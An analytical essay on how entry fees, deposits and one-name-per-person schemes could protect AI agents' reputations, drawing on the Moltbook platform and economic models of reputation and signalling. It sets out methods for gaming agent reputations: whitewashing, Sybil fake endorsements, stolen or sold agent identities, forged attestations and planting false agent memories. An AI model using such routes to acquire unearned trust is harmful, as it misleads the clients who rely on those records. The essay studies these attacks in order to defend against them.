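# Costly identity as a safeguard for AI track records and attestations

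## Track records, attestations and the ways to re-create them cheaply

People usually judge strangers by their track records and by what others attest about them. Both kinds of evidence depend on a name, which is worth little if its holder can freely discard it or create a hundred more. Costly identity makes names harder to replace or multiply, through entry fees, security deposits, or limits on how many names one person may hold. It is less clear that this can work for AI agents, which are language models given tools and instructions to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. An operator can copy, edit or replace an agent in seconds, and a new name for it may cost nothing.

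### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, comment and vote. Agents earned "karma" from other agents' votes. A screenshot on software developer Simon Willison's blog shows how agents joined. The owner sent the agent a link to an instruction file, the agent signed up and returned a claim link, and the owner posted a tweet to prove ownership.

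Within days, Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz then found that the site had left its whole database open. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit the rate of sign-ups, so a short loop of code could register millions of agents. It also couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

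The average of 88 agent accounts per owner may be misleading. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli of Wiz had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If those accounts are among the 1.5 million, he created two thirds of the total and the other owners averaged about 30 each. The 17,000 owners are also accounts rather than people, and one person can hold several.

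*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 184,909 agents, about 12% of the registered total, posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October. The worst flooding came from only four accounts, which posted within a second of one another. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that they produced 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%.

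Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*, a Meta executive told colleagues that the Moltbook team had set up a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". At launch, Moltbook used a tweet to link each agent to its owner.

Karma is a simple *track record*, the accumulated evidence of past conduct or performance attached to one *identifier* (the name, key or account that others see). The owner's tweet is a rudimentary *attestation*, a signed statement by a person, organisation or device that something is true of an AI system. The signer is the *attester*, such as an auditor who certifies a model or a processor that signs a report of the software it has loaded. The *relying party* uses the track record or attestation to decide whether to trust the system. The *principal* is the person or organisation that the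 agent acts for and that must answer for it.

### The identifier and the configuration

A track record is attached to an identifier, but the agent's *configuration*, meaning everything that determines how it behaves, produces the work. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) calls the identifier the container and points out that nearly all current schemes for identifying agents check only the container. The configuration has at least six parts, and each can change while the identifier stays the same.

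| Part | A change that leaves the name as it was |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider updates the model, or the operator moves to another company's |
| Instructions | The operator rewrites the text that sets the agent's character and rules |
| Tools | The operator grants access to, say, a payment system |
| Memory | The operator wipes or edits it, or an attacker plants false entries |
| Control code | A dispatcher that farms work out to several models replaces a single model |
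| Running environment | New material in the model's working context alters what it does |

On Moltbook, some of these were plain text files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists the main ones as SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md. Together they held an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and gave it continuity between sessions. Editing these files was enough to give a well-regarded agent a new character.

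Such changes vary widely in how much they matter. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a persona written into the prompt raised the toxicity of a model's output up to sixfold without any change to the weights, and an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries with a 98.2% success rate. Those are extreme cases, and correcting a typing error in the instructions probably does not make a new agent. Hu and colleagues conclude that agents cannot bear reputations at all. One can accept that an unchanged name is no evidence of an unchanged system without going that far.

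An agent's identity can also change owners. On a public registry of the ERC-8004 type, each identity is a token that its holder can transfer. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on one such registry and records 1,961 ownership transfers involving 1,816 of them. Some transfers are innocent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes one account that received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses, so this apparently huge owner was mostly a distributor.

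### Five routes to an undeserved record

The simplest way to escape a bad record is to drop the name attached to it and return under a new one, which is called *whitewashing*. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes how this works where nobody has the authority to issue identities. An agent cheats, then presents itself as a different agent at the next encounter. Whitewashing works only if new identifiers are cheap to obtain and other parties treat a newcomer about as well as they treated the old name.

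Fake endorsement also needs cheap identifiers, and more of them. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent holds four identities and uses A, B and C to report good dealings with D. A counterparty that looks up D sees reports from what seem to be three independent clients, which make any honest complaint hard to notice. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many. It is profitable as long as creating the identities costs less than the misplaced trust brings in.

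An operator can also get a clean record by luck. An agent that spoils one job in ten will complete 20 jobs without a mistake about 12% of the time, so an operator who starts fifty such agents under fifty names can expect about six spotless records and can quietly retire the rest. Every entry in those six records is true. An operator who runs the trials in public needs cheap identifiers, but a developer who tries fifty configurations in private and publishes only the best result needs only one identifier.

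A good record can also end up attached to a system that did not earn it. The operator may swap the configuration behind the name, sell the name or have it stolen. Moltbook's open database held the login keys of every agent, including one with a karma of 502,223, and Wiz found that a single request to the site's interface could take over any of them. Copying is a weaker variant. Hu and colleagues describe an adversary who clones a trusted agent, modifies the clone and exploits the resemblance, but the clone has a new name and does not inherit the old record, so it fools only a relying party who mistakes resemblance for identity. Swaps, sales and thefts need no new identifier. If anything, costly identity makes them more attractive, because a good name that is harder to build will sell for more.

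The last route, which again needs only one identifier, is to forge an attestation or buy one. A forger needs the attester's signing key or an equivalent secret, such as the tokens that owners used to claim their agents, which the Moltbook database also exposed. A buyer needs an attester who will sign for money. Reid and colleagues note that the technical standards for signed agent credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists, so a relying party has little basis for judging an unfamiliar signature.

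A higher price for new identifiers helps against whitewashing, fake endorsement and the kind of selection that happens in public. It does nothing directly about a swapped model or a purchased certificate, which call for evidence about which configuration is running and for attesters who have something to lose themselves.

### Why one party can pose as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gives the standard argument that a system cannot, at least without help, ensure that each party holds only one name. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, which guard against failure by giving the same file or task to several machines. This gives no protection if those machines are really one machine under different names.

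His model assumes, in the defenders' favor, that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and the cryptography holds. A participant knows the others only through their messages. It can seek evidence on whether two names belong to different parties from a trusted agency (if there is one), its own tests, and participants it has already accepted.

The only direct way for two names to prove that they are distinct is to do something together that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same short interval. Such a test measures resources rather than counting parties, so an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system wants to admit can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. A network open to ordinary laptops therefore has to accept that somebody with the computing power of a thousand laptops can pass as a thousand members.

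The tests must also happen at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can reuse one computer to pass them under any number of names, one after another. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the data it gave each name to store. But then honest members have to keep most of their disks full of test data for as long as they belong.

A network is even easier to attack if it admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for. An attacker who obtains q names by any means can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even a machine too weak to support two names at once can gain many names if the honest members run their tests at different times. It divides those members into groups of q and presents a different name to each group, which then vouches for that name. With 10,000 honest members and q = 10, the machine gets 1,000 names.

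Avoiding these problems is only possible if participants have nearly equal resources, tests run at the same moment across the whole system, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad members. Douceur argued that no large network could meet all three conditions.

His result is a little narrower than people sometimes make it. It shows that a system without an authority cannot tell how many distinct participants it has, but not that names must be free. If the entry test is computing power, an attacker can reuse the same power for each new name. Money need not work that way, because a fee is gone once paid and a deposit can stay locked for as long as the name is in use. A rich attacker can still buy many names, but has to pay for each one. Even Hu and colleagues, who doubt the whole approach, concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks uneconomic.

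Douceur also warned that a system can depend on an authority without anyone noticing. One storage network of the time identified machines partly by their internet address, so it implicitly relied on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of that protection. Moltbook similarly relied on Twitter, because ownership rested on a tweet, and its count of owners could be no more reliable than Twitter's control over duplicate accounts.

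Later work has not solved the problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into about eleven approaches and found no general solution. Resource tests were the most common proposal, despite Douceur's argument. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues wrote that they knew of no deployed reputation system that met their requirement of resistance to Sybil attacks. They propose binding each agent to a verified human principal, so that a reputation system can disregard endorsements that all lead back to the same person. This is sensible, but it concedes Douceur's 2002 argument because it still depends on someone to verify identities.

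### A bookkeeping agent

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeping agent has completed 200 jobs under one name without a complaint. A small firm relies on that record and gives the agent access to its bank account. The agent's operator, who is the principal here, could use that access to steal $5,000 once.

The 200 jobs are real, the agent has its original name, and nobody has changed its configuration, so none of the five routes is involved. But an agent might need only an afternoon to build a record that might take a human bookkeeper years. Hu and colleagues use the term "speed washing" for abusing this speed by completing many small, low-stakes jobs and then using the resulting trust for one large job.

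The firm is using the record in two ways. It is a forecast, since an agent that got 200 sets of books right will probably get the next set right. It is also a kind of hostage, since the operator stands to lose it. For theft the hostage matters more, and there is a simple test of whether it is big enough. Misconduct is deterred when

p × V ≥ G

where G is the gain from the misconduct, V is what the operator loses if the name becomes worthless, and p is the probability that the misconduct leads to that loss. With G at 5,000 dollars and certain discovery, the name has to be worth at least 5,000 dollars to its operator. If the theft comes to light only half the time, it has to be worth 10,000, and at one time in five, 25,000. (Fines and lawsuits would add to the left-hand side wherever the client can find the operator.)

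V is what the operator loses by starting again under a new name instead of carrying on under the old one. It includes the price of the new name, any deposit forfeited, and whatever worse terms a newcomer has to accept. V is easy to overestimate by counting the earnings from the 200 jobs, which the operator keeps either way. Where registration is free and clients treat newcomers like anyone else, V is zero, and perfect detection would not help.

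Whoever gains from abusing a track record must also be the one who loses when it is ruined. A thief who steals an agent's login key, as anyone could have done on Moltbook for a few days, exploits a record that someone else built and loses nothing when it is ruined.

Cheating "once" can mean cheating many clients at the same time, because an agent can run many copies under the same name. If forty clients have given it access to their accounts and the operator can rob all of them before the first complaint arrives, the operator risks only one name for a G of 200,000 dollars.

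## What free identities cost and what an entry fee buys

The bookkeeping agent's name can deter theft only if clients treat newcomers worse than established agents or somebody charges for new names. Both options burden honest newcomers as well as returning cheats. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how large that burden has to be.

They were writing about the early web, where people could already change names with a few keystrokes. One of their cases is an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, which a girl calling herself Kim deceived for months. Afterwards many parents stopped posting, the members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

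### Why forgiving newcomers fails

In Friedman and Resnick's model, each member of a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma with a new random partner every round. If both players cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Defecting therefore earns a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the partner does.

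At the end of each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives, so the average player stays for 1/α rounds. Nobody knows in advance when they will leave. Everyone can look up the full history of every identifier, but before any round a player can take a new identifier for free and look exactly like a new arrival.

If players could not change names, a simple rule would be enough to sustain cooperation. Each player cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last round, and defects against anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. The rule holds as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, meaning that no more than half the players leave each round. Everyone then earns 1 per round, the most they can all earn at once.

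This breaks down when names are free, because a player can defect, change names, and meet new partners who cooperate because they take the player for a newcomer. Doing this repeatedly earns 2 per round, while honest play earns 1.

The players could instead punish the whole group, with everyone defecting forever once anyone defects, which in theory would deter everyone from defecting first. But people hit the wrong key or lose their connection, and under this rule one such mistake ends cooperation permanently. In a milder version, players go back to cooperating after a few rounds, but in a large population new mistakes usually prevent this. With 10,000 players and one mistake per thousand moves, about ten players make a mistake every round. A single malicious player could cause the same damage on purpose.

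### Paying dues

Rewarding good records works better than punishing bad ones. Under the rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", two established players in good standing cooperate, as do two newcomers. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. If a player breaks the rule, others always defect against the old name, so the player does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

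To limit the waste, established players should exploit newcomers only as often as deterrence requires. Call that probability q. Someone who cheats gains 1 now and returns next round as a newcomer, again with probability 1 − α of still being there. If the next partner is established (probability 1 − α), the partner's defection costs the cheat 2. If the next partner is a newcomer (probability α), the cheat forgoes the extra 1 that an established player would have taken. Leaving out small corrections for mistakes and population size, the expected loss is

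q(1 − α)[2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α)

and it cancels the gain of 1 when q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

In any round, a share α(1 − α) of the players are established players facing a newcomer. A fraction q of them defect, and each defection takes one unit out of the total. Multiplying gives a loss of α/(2 − α), so the average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 when identities are fixed. The figures below follow from these formulas.

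| Share leaving each round (α) | Average stay | How often established players exploit newcomers | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 rounds | 51% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 rounds | 58% | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 4 rounds | 76% | 14.3% |

Friedman and Resnick's main theorem is that no other convention does noticeably better when α is below 0.3, the population is large, and mistakes are rare. They first show that established players must do better than newcomers by a certain margin on average, or somebody will cheat and come back as a newcomer. They then show that the most efficient way to create that margin is for established players to take from newcomers, because the established player gains half of what the newcomer loses. A slow start, in which newcomers play for small stakes until they have a record, is less efficient because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

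Much cooperation therefore survives even when identities are free. When a quarter of the players leave each round, the system still keeps about 86% of its value. Each player loses a little over half a unit in a lifetime, almost regardless of turnover, but that is a much larger share of earnings for players who stay four rounds than for those who stay a hundred.

This matters for AI agents because operators replace them often. If each replacement arrives under a new name, other parties can't tell it from a returning cheat, so it faces the same dues as any other newcomer. The formula for q also gives a value above 1 when α exceeds about 0.38. Beyond that point, even making newcomers suffer every time they meet an established player would not stop cheats from renaming themselves. A single round of dues therefore cannot protect a market in which agents last fewer than about 2.6 rounds on average.

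The model also assumes milder conditions than an agent market may have. Cheating gains a player only as much as one honest round does, whereas the bookkeeping agent's operator could steal far more than the profit on one job. Larger gains from cheating require larger dues, so the percentages in the table are closer to minimums than to predictions. The model also limits each player to one name at a time. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which applies the same trade-off to AI agents, points out that an operator with cheap identities can run several at once.

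Dues can take the form of worse terms for newcomers, not only open cheating. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping but shipped to known buyers at once. In online trades of Magic cards, a trader without a record had to send a card first and hope the other trader would send one in return.

### Charging for the name

The system's operator can make the dues explicit by charging an entry fee for each identifier. Other players can then trust newcomers from the first round, because a cheat who returns under a new identifier has to pay again. The fee itself wastes nothing, because it only transfers money. A long registration form would also deter cheats, but it would waste everyone's time.

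A fee also has a practical advantage over a deposit, because collecting a fee doesn't require anyone to decide whether an owner has misbehaved and should forfeit their money.

The system's operator must decide what to do with the fees. If the operator shares each round's fees among the players of the previous round, those who stay for an average time get their money back, but those who expect to leave early do not, and some people will stay on just to collect. If the operator keeps the money or gives it to charity, these distortions disappear, but the fee becomes a real cost and some honest people will not pay it.

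Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with two kinds of player at α = 0.1. A poor player values each unit of money at 1, while a rich player values it at only 0.01. They don't calculate the fee, but their payoffs imply one. A rich player who cheats gains 1 and, with probability 0.9, has to buy a new name next round, which feels like losing 0.01 times the fee. To deter the rich player, the fee must be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111. A poor player who cooperates for ten rounds earns only 10, and so will never pay 111 to enter. If the system lowers the fee to 10 so that the poor can just about afford it, buying a new name feels to the rich player like losing only 0.1, far less than the 1 gained by cheating each round.

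No single fee works for both. The same problem arises when players value money equally but have different amounts to gain from cheating. This is usually the case with agents, since one may answer trivia questions while another pays invoices. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that the cost of influencing an agent's score rise with the value the score controls. An entry fee can't easily do this, because the system charges it before anyone knows what the agent will be trusted with.

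At the other extreme, where identities cost almost nothing, people register them without using them. The same study found that most identities on the ERC-8004 registries were placeholders rather than working agents. Even a small fee would probably reduce the number of placeholders, though it would not stop a thief.

### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to let people commit to a single name. A trusted intermediary issues "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, at most one per person for each "arena", such as an auction site or a family of support groups. People can still use ordinary names, but everyone defects against those who do. Anyone who wants to be trusted therefore takes a once-in-a-lifetime identifier and gives up the option of starting afresh. This brings the payoff back to 1, and it works for rich and poor alike because nobody has to pay.

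An entry fee also doesn't require people to reveal who they are. *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (Ford and Strauss, 2008) argues that accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous.

A *blind signature* keeps the name secret. Friedman and Resnick explain it with the example of a sealed envelope. Alice writes her new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks her signature and confirms that she has not asked before. It then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside. Alice opens the envelope and has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. In the electronic version, the pseudonym is a cryptographic key, and Alice seals it by multiplying it by a random number she can later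 remove.

Some gaps remain. If Alice uses her pseudonym right away, the intermediary can guess that it belongs to the last person who asked for one, so she should wait a random time. Someone can also collect several pseudonyms by borrowing or buying other people's real identities. The intermediary has to be a monopoly or share its list with competitors, because otherwise people could get a pseudonym from each. Somebody also has to decide how large an arena is. A single identifier for the whole internet would make it hard to escape a record of bad conduct, but it would also link a person's posts in an Alcoholics Anonymous group to everything else they do online.

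The model barely covers a harsher consequence of once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. People lose passwords and keys, and someone who loses such an identifier is left with an ordinary one that nobody trusts, unless the intermediary can cancel the old name and issue another. But if the intermediary does this too readily, it makes whitewashing possible again.

For AI agents, the scheme can only limit names per principal. An agent has no lifetime and no prior identity for an intermediary to check, so an operator could get around a limit of one name per agent by starting another agent. A limit of one name per person would make all of an operator's agents share a record, or at least the consequences of a bad one. The limit's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether companies can also have names and how cheaply they can be set up.

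### The premium that keeps a seller honest

Economists had reached much the same conclusion about ordinary firms twenty years earlier. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered a firm whose customers can't judge quality before they buy and can't sue afterwards. They assumed that reputation was as powerful as it could be, so that if the firm cheated one customer, all customers would know by the next period and never again pay it a high-quality price.

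This is still not enough, because in a perfectly competitive market the price just covers the cost. The firm earns nothing extra on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave, and it will always cheat. To keep it honest, customers have to pay a premium over what the good costs to make, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". The stream of future premiums has to be worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

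However, a premium attracts competitors, who can't undercut it because customers take a lower price as a sign of bad quality. They instead compete by spending on things that become worthless if they lose their customers, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. In equilibrium, this spending uses up the premium. The firm makes only a normal return, and it would lose its sunk investment if cheating drove customers away. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* disputes the last step. It argues that sunk spending brings firms no profit if they differ only in whether they choose to cheat, and that such spending makes sense only when it also reveals something hidden about them, such as low costs.

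Two of Klein and Leffler's assumptions seem doubtful for AI agents. In a footnote, they assume that a firm that has lost its customers can't return to the industry under a new name, which rules out whitewashing. They also assume that a cheating firm won't expand its sales too much before customers find out, because otherwise a price premium might not work. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the extra sales must stay below 20 times the firm's honest output. They found this easy to accept because factories can't suddenly expand that much at a reasonable cost. An operator who can copy an agent could do so if enough clients were willing to hire the copies.

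Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived how large the premium has to be. In the version he gave in the 1980 working paper, a seller of quality q has costs of c(q) per item, and could instead deliver the minimum quality q₀ for c(q₀). With an interest rate of r per period, the price that keeps the seller honest is

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

The seller can earn p(q) − c(q₀) once and leave, or earn p(q) − c(q) in this and every later period. The formula gives the price that makes the two options equally valuable. If an honest job costs 100 dollars, a careless one costs 40, and r is 1%, the premium is only 60 cents.

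New sellers have to sell their first item for less than this, at c(q₀), as if it were of minimum quality. If they could charge more, swindlers would enter, sell worthless goods for one period, and leave. In the example, an honest newcomer spends 100 dollars on a job that brings in 40, and the premium on later sales just repays the lost 60 with interest. This low introductory price is a form of Friedman and Resnick's dues.

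The premium grows with the time customers take to notice bad quality. If they need n periods rather than one, (1 + r)ⁿ − 1 replaces r in the formula. With ten periods, the 60 cents become 6.28 dollars. The premium depends on the calendar time until discovery, so AI agents don't escape this by working fast. A job that takes a minute makes for a very short period with almost no interest, but if the client reviews the books once a month, an agent working around the clock completes some 43,000 of those periods between reviews.

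The arrangement would fail if everyone knew when a seller would retire. In the last period the seller has no future sales to lose, so customers won't pay for high quality. The seller then has no high-quality sales to lose by cheating in the period before, so customers won't pay for high quality then either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first period. Klein and Leffler avoid this problem by assuming that customers can't name the date on which a firm will stop. Friedman and Resnick's players don't know their own exit dates either. But an operator who plans to replace an agent does know the date, and just before the replacement the agent's good reputation is worth nothing to the operator unless the name will stay in use or somebody will buy it.

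### Starting over with a new partner

All of these models give the public a good deal of information. In another group of models, nobody can look up anyone's past, and people can respond to a cheat only by leaving. *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) reviews this work, including Ghosh and Ray's 1996 paper. If a cheat can find a new partner at once and begin on equally good terms, no relationship is safe, so every new relationship has to begin with some loss.

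The loss at the start of a relationship can take the form of gifts or reduced cooperation. Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, argued that people exchange gifts when they start a relationship because this makes it expensive to keep changing partners. Gifts with little practical use work best, since someone who kept changing partners would recover part of the expense from any useful gifts they received. In *The formation of cooperative relationships* (Kranton, 1996), new partners post a "bond" by accepting lower benefits at first. Ghosh and Ray show that partners who cooperate little or not at all for a while, and then fully, can do as well as they would under the best scheme of deliberate waste.

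As Kranton also noticed, though, two people who have just met would rather skip the costly beginning. As long as everyone else insists on it, neither of them can cheat and start again cheaply, so they are safe without it. But if every pair reasons this way, nobody insists on it and the protection disappears.

Uncertainty about the partner can solve the problem. In Ghosh and Ray's version, some people are habitual cheats who never look ahead. A sensible person then starts small out of self-interest, as a lender might make a small "testing loan" to a new borrower. As a side effect, this caution makes anyone who starts over worse off. If there are enough habitual cheats, but not so many that cooperation fails entirely, couples can do what is best for themselves without harming the general norm.

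Clients of AI agents could well be tempted to skip the period in which a new agent must wait for good work. A client who can test a new agent thoroughly in an hour has little reason to impose that wait, and will rely on other clients to discourage agents from taking new names. Friedman and Resnick's dues are less vulnerable to this problem, because the established player gains part of what the newcomer loses and so has a reason to collect them.

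### What an established name earned on eBay

These theories all predict that an established name earns more than a new one. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, tested this with an experienced dealer in vintage postcards who had a rating above 2,000 and one negative comment. The dealer put together 200 pairs of similar lots and, within each pair, randomly assigned one lot to be sold under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. Shipping, payment and service were the same for every lot.

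In the 198 pairs analyzed, the dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under his established name and 56% of those under the new names. Taking unsold lots into account, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more under the established name, or $1.23 at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to nearly 19%. Some of the difference may come from old customers rather than the public rating, since people who had previously left feedback for the dealer accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots under the established name and 11% on the others.

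Fifteen earlier studies had compared sellers with different ratings and mostly found that good ratings raised prices. All but one relied on existing sales, so they could not fully separate the effect of ratings from the effect of better photographs, descriptions or replies to questions, a problem the experiment mostly avoided.

In a second experiment, the researchers bought from some of the new names and left one or two negative comments. They found no measurable effect across 35 pairs of lots. The new names with negative comments sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, but buyers would pay slightly more to the names with negative comments in more pairs than the reverse. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never opened the list of comments. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the comments were brief and came from accounts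 without any record. It is still consistent with a market where a good record helps a seller but a bad one is hardly worse than having no record.

The experiment can't show whether an 8% premium is enough to keep sellers honest. A seller who takes 15 dollars for a lot and never ships it gains about as much as the premium brings in over twelve sales. A dealer who lists dozens of lots a week would be foolish to give up the premium on future sales for one theft. But a seller who could cheat a hundred buyers in the same week would gain as much as the premium on about 1,200 sales, and it is much less clear that the seller's name is worth that much.

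### A fee for the bookkeeping agent

The operator of the bookkeeping agent can steal 5,000 dollars. Suppose that clients pay a new agent 20 dollars less per job than an established one until it has completed 200 jobs. (If the eBay premium carried over, which nobody has shown, this would be the discount on a job worth about 250 dollars.) If the theft is certain to be discovered, the operator has to rebuild that standing under a new name, which costs 200 × 20 = 4,000 dollars. The theft still yields a profit of 1,000 dollars. An entry fee of 1,000 dollars for each new name would cancel that profit, and a slightly higher fee would leave the operator worse off for stealing.

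The agent's speed doesn't help as long as the discount is real. It may finish the 200 jobs in an afternoon, but it still earns 4,000 dollars less for them. But if the operator can hire its own agent under false names and leave glowing reviews, that loss shrinks to almost nothing, and the fee has to provide nearly all of the deterrent.

The required fee also depends heavily on how often and how quickly thefts are detected. If only half of all thefts are detected, it rises to 6,000 dollars. If the operator can rob forty clients before the first one complains, it rises to 196,000 dollars, even if every theft is eventually detected.

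Every honest newcomer also pays the fee. A 1,000-dollar fee spread over 200 jobs comes to 5 dollars a job, which many operators could afford. Someone who plans to retire an agent after ten jobs would pay 100 dollars a job.

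## When a costly signal separates honest from dishonest senders

The bookkeeping agent's entry fee deters theft because an operator who steals has to pay it again. It doesn't help a new client judge the operator, since a careful bookkeeper and a crook pay the same 1,000 dollars. Other costs do reveal something about whoever bears them. A *costly signal* is an action that conveys information because it is worthwhile for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. Economists worked out the basic logic in the 1970s, and biologists have debated the role of the cost since then.

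### Spence's job applicants

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can't see how productive an applicant is. Some applicants would produce 1 and others 2, and competing employers pay whatever they expect an applicant to produce. Applicants can get an education, which in the simplest version of the model teaches them nothing useful. Getting y units of education costs a less productive applicant y, in money and effort, and a more productive one y/2.

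Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached education level y and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then choose either y or no education, because any other level adds cost without raising their pay. A less productive applicant earns 1 without the education and nets 2 − y with it, so it isn't worth getting if y is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − y/2 with it, so it is worth getting if y is below 2. For any y between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education. Employers then find that they judged everyone correctly and have no reason to change what they pay.

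The table shows what each type keeps when y is 1.5, and what happens if the signal costs both types the same.

| | No signal | Signal costs 1.5 and 0.75 | Signal costs both 1.5 | Signal costs both 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| More productive | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the signal costs everyone 1.5, nobody buys it, and if it costs everyone 0.5, everybody does. Employers learn nothing in either case, and in the second they would soon stop paying extra for it.

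The condition is easier to see without the y. An applicant whom employers take to be productive earns 1 more than the others. If the signal costs the productive type c_H and the unproductive type c_L, it separates them when

c_H < 1 < c_L

A cost that is the same for honest and dishonest senders can't separate them, because it would have to be both below 1 and above 1. Separation doesn't require the honest sender's cost, c_H, to be large or even positive, a point that later became the main dispute in biology.

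A signal that separates people can still be wasteful. Nothing in the model pushes employers toward the lowest y that works, and at y = 1.9 the more productive applicants spend 0.95 to earn 1 more. Everyone may even be worse off than if signalling were impossible. If half the applicants are of each type and employers can't tell them apart, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With signalling, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep 2 − y/2, which is below 1.5 for every y above 1.

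### The handicap principle

Biologists faced a similar problem in explaining the peacock's tail, which attracts females but presumably makes it harder to stay alive. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that females can trust the tail as a sign of quality because it is a burden that only a high-quality male could survive. Zahavi later extended this "handicap principle" to all signals and argued that they had to be wasteful to be believed.

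*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) gives a hostile but detailed history of the idea. Most theorists at first rejected it because their models showed that a fixed burden did not spread in the way Zahavi claimed. In a two-page letter of 1977, Zahavi then suggested instead that males might adjust the size of their display to their own condition, because the same display is a greater burden for a weak male than for a strong one. Spence had made essentially the same argument four years earlier.

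Alan Grafen turned Zahavi's handicap principle into a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, each male grows an ornament, and females, who can't see his quality, infer it from the ornament's size. In equilibrium, no male would do better with a larger or smaller ornament, and females would do no better with a different rule for inferring quality. If making the ornament a little larger harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, ornament size rises with quality and females can infer quality from size accurately. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and the handicap principle soon became the standard explanation of honest signals.

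Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports only the 1977 letter. Males in the model waste nothing. Each grows the ornament that suits him best, and selection favors honest ornaments despite their cost. The extra cost that a weak male would bear keeps him from growing a large ornament, regardless of the total cost to honest males.

A model that Penn and Számadó credit to Magnus Enquist shows how signals can stay honest without any cost to honest senders. Two animals, each either weak or strong, compete for food, and before fighting each can give one of two cost-free signals. A weak animal that signals "strong" will scare off other weak animals and get the food without a fight, but it will also end up fighting strong animals that it could have avoided. If the harm from those fights outweighs the food gained by bluffing, weak animals do best to signal that they are weak, so in equilibrium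 no animal bluffs or suffers the penalty for bluffing.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved this for a much wider class of models. One of their cases is a chick begging its parent for food. The chick gets a benefit B(z) from an amount z, and the parent does best to give it some amount ẑ that depends on how needy the chick is. If begging were free, the chick would want more than ẑ. Honesty therefore needs a "trade-off function" T that, when added to B, makes ẑ the best amount for the chick as well. Its general form is

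T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The second term cancels what the chick would gain by asking for slightly more. The third, with ε above zero, ensures that ẑ is the chick's best choice rather than its worst. D is what the begging itself adds to the chick's fitness, apart from the food, when the chick asks for exactly the right amount. D is the same whatever the chick asks for, so it doesn't affect which request is best. It can be negative, zero or positive. A negative D means that honest begging reduces the chick's fitness, apart from the food, and a positive D means that it benefits the chick even apart from the parent's response.

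### What the defenders reply

In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) later accepted much of this. They agree that honest signals can cost almost nothing, provided that faking them would be costly. They ask instead why some signals are as extravagant as the peacock's tail while others are small and drab.

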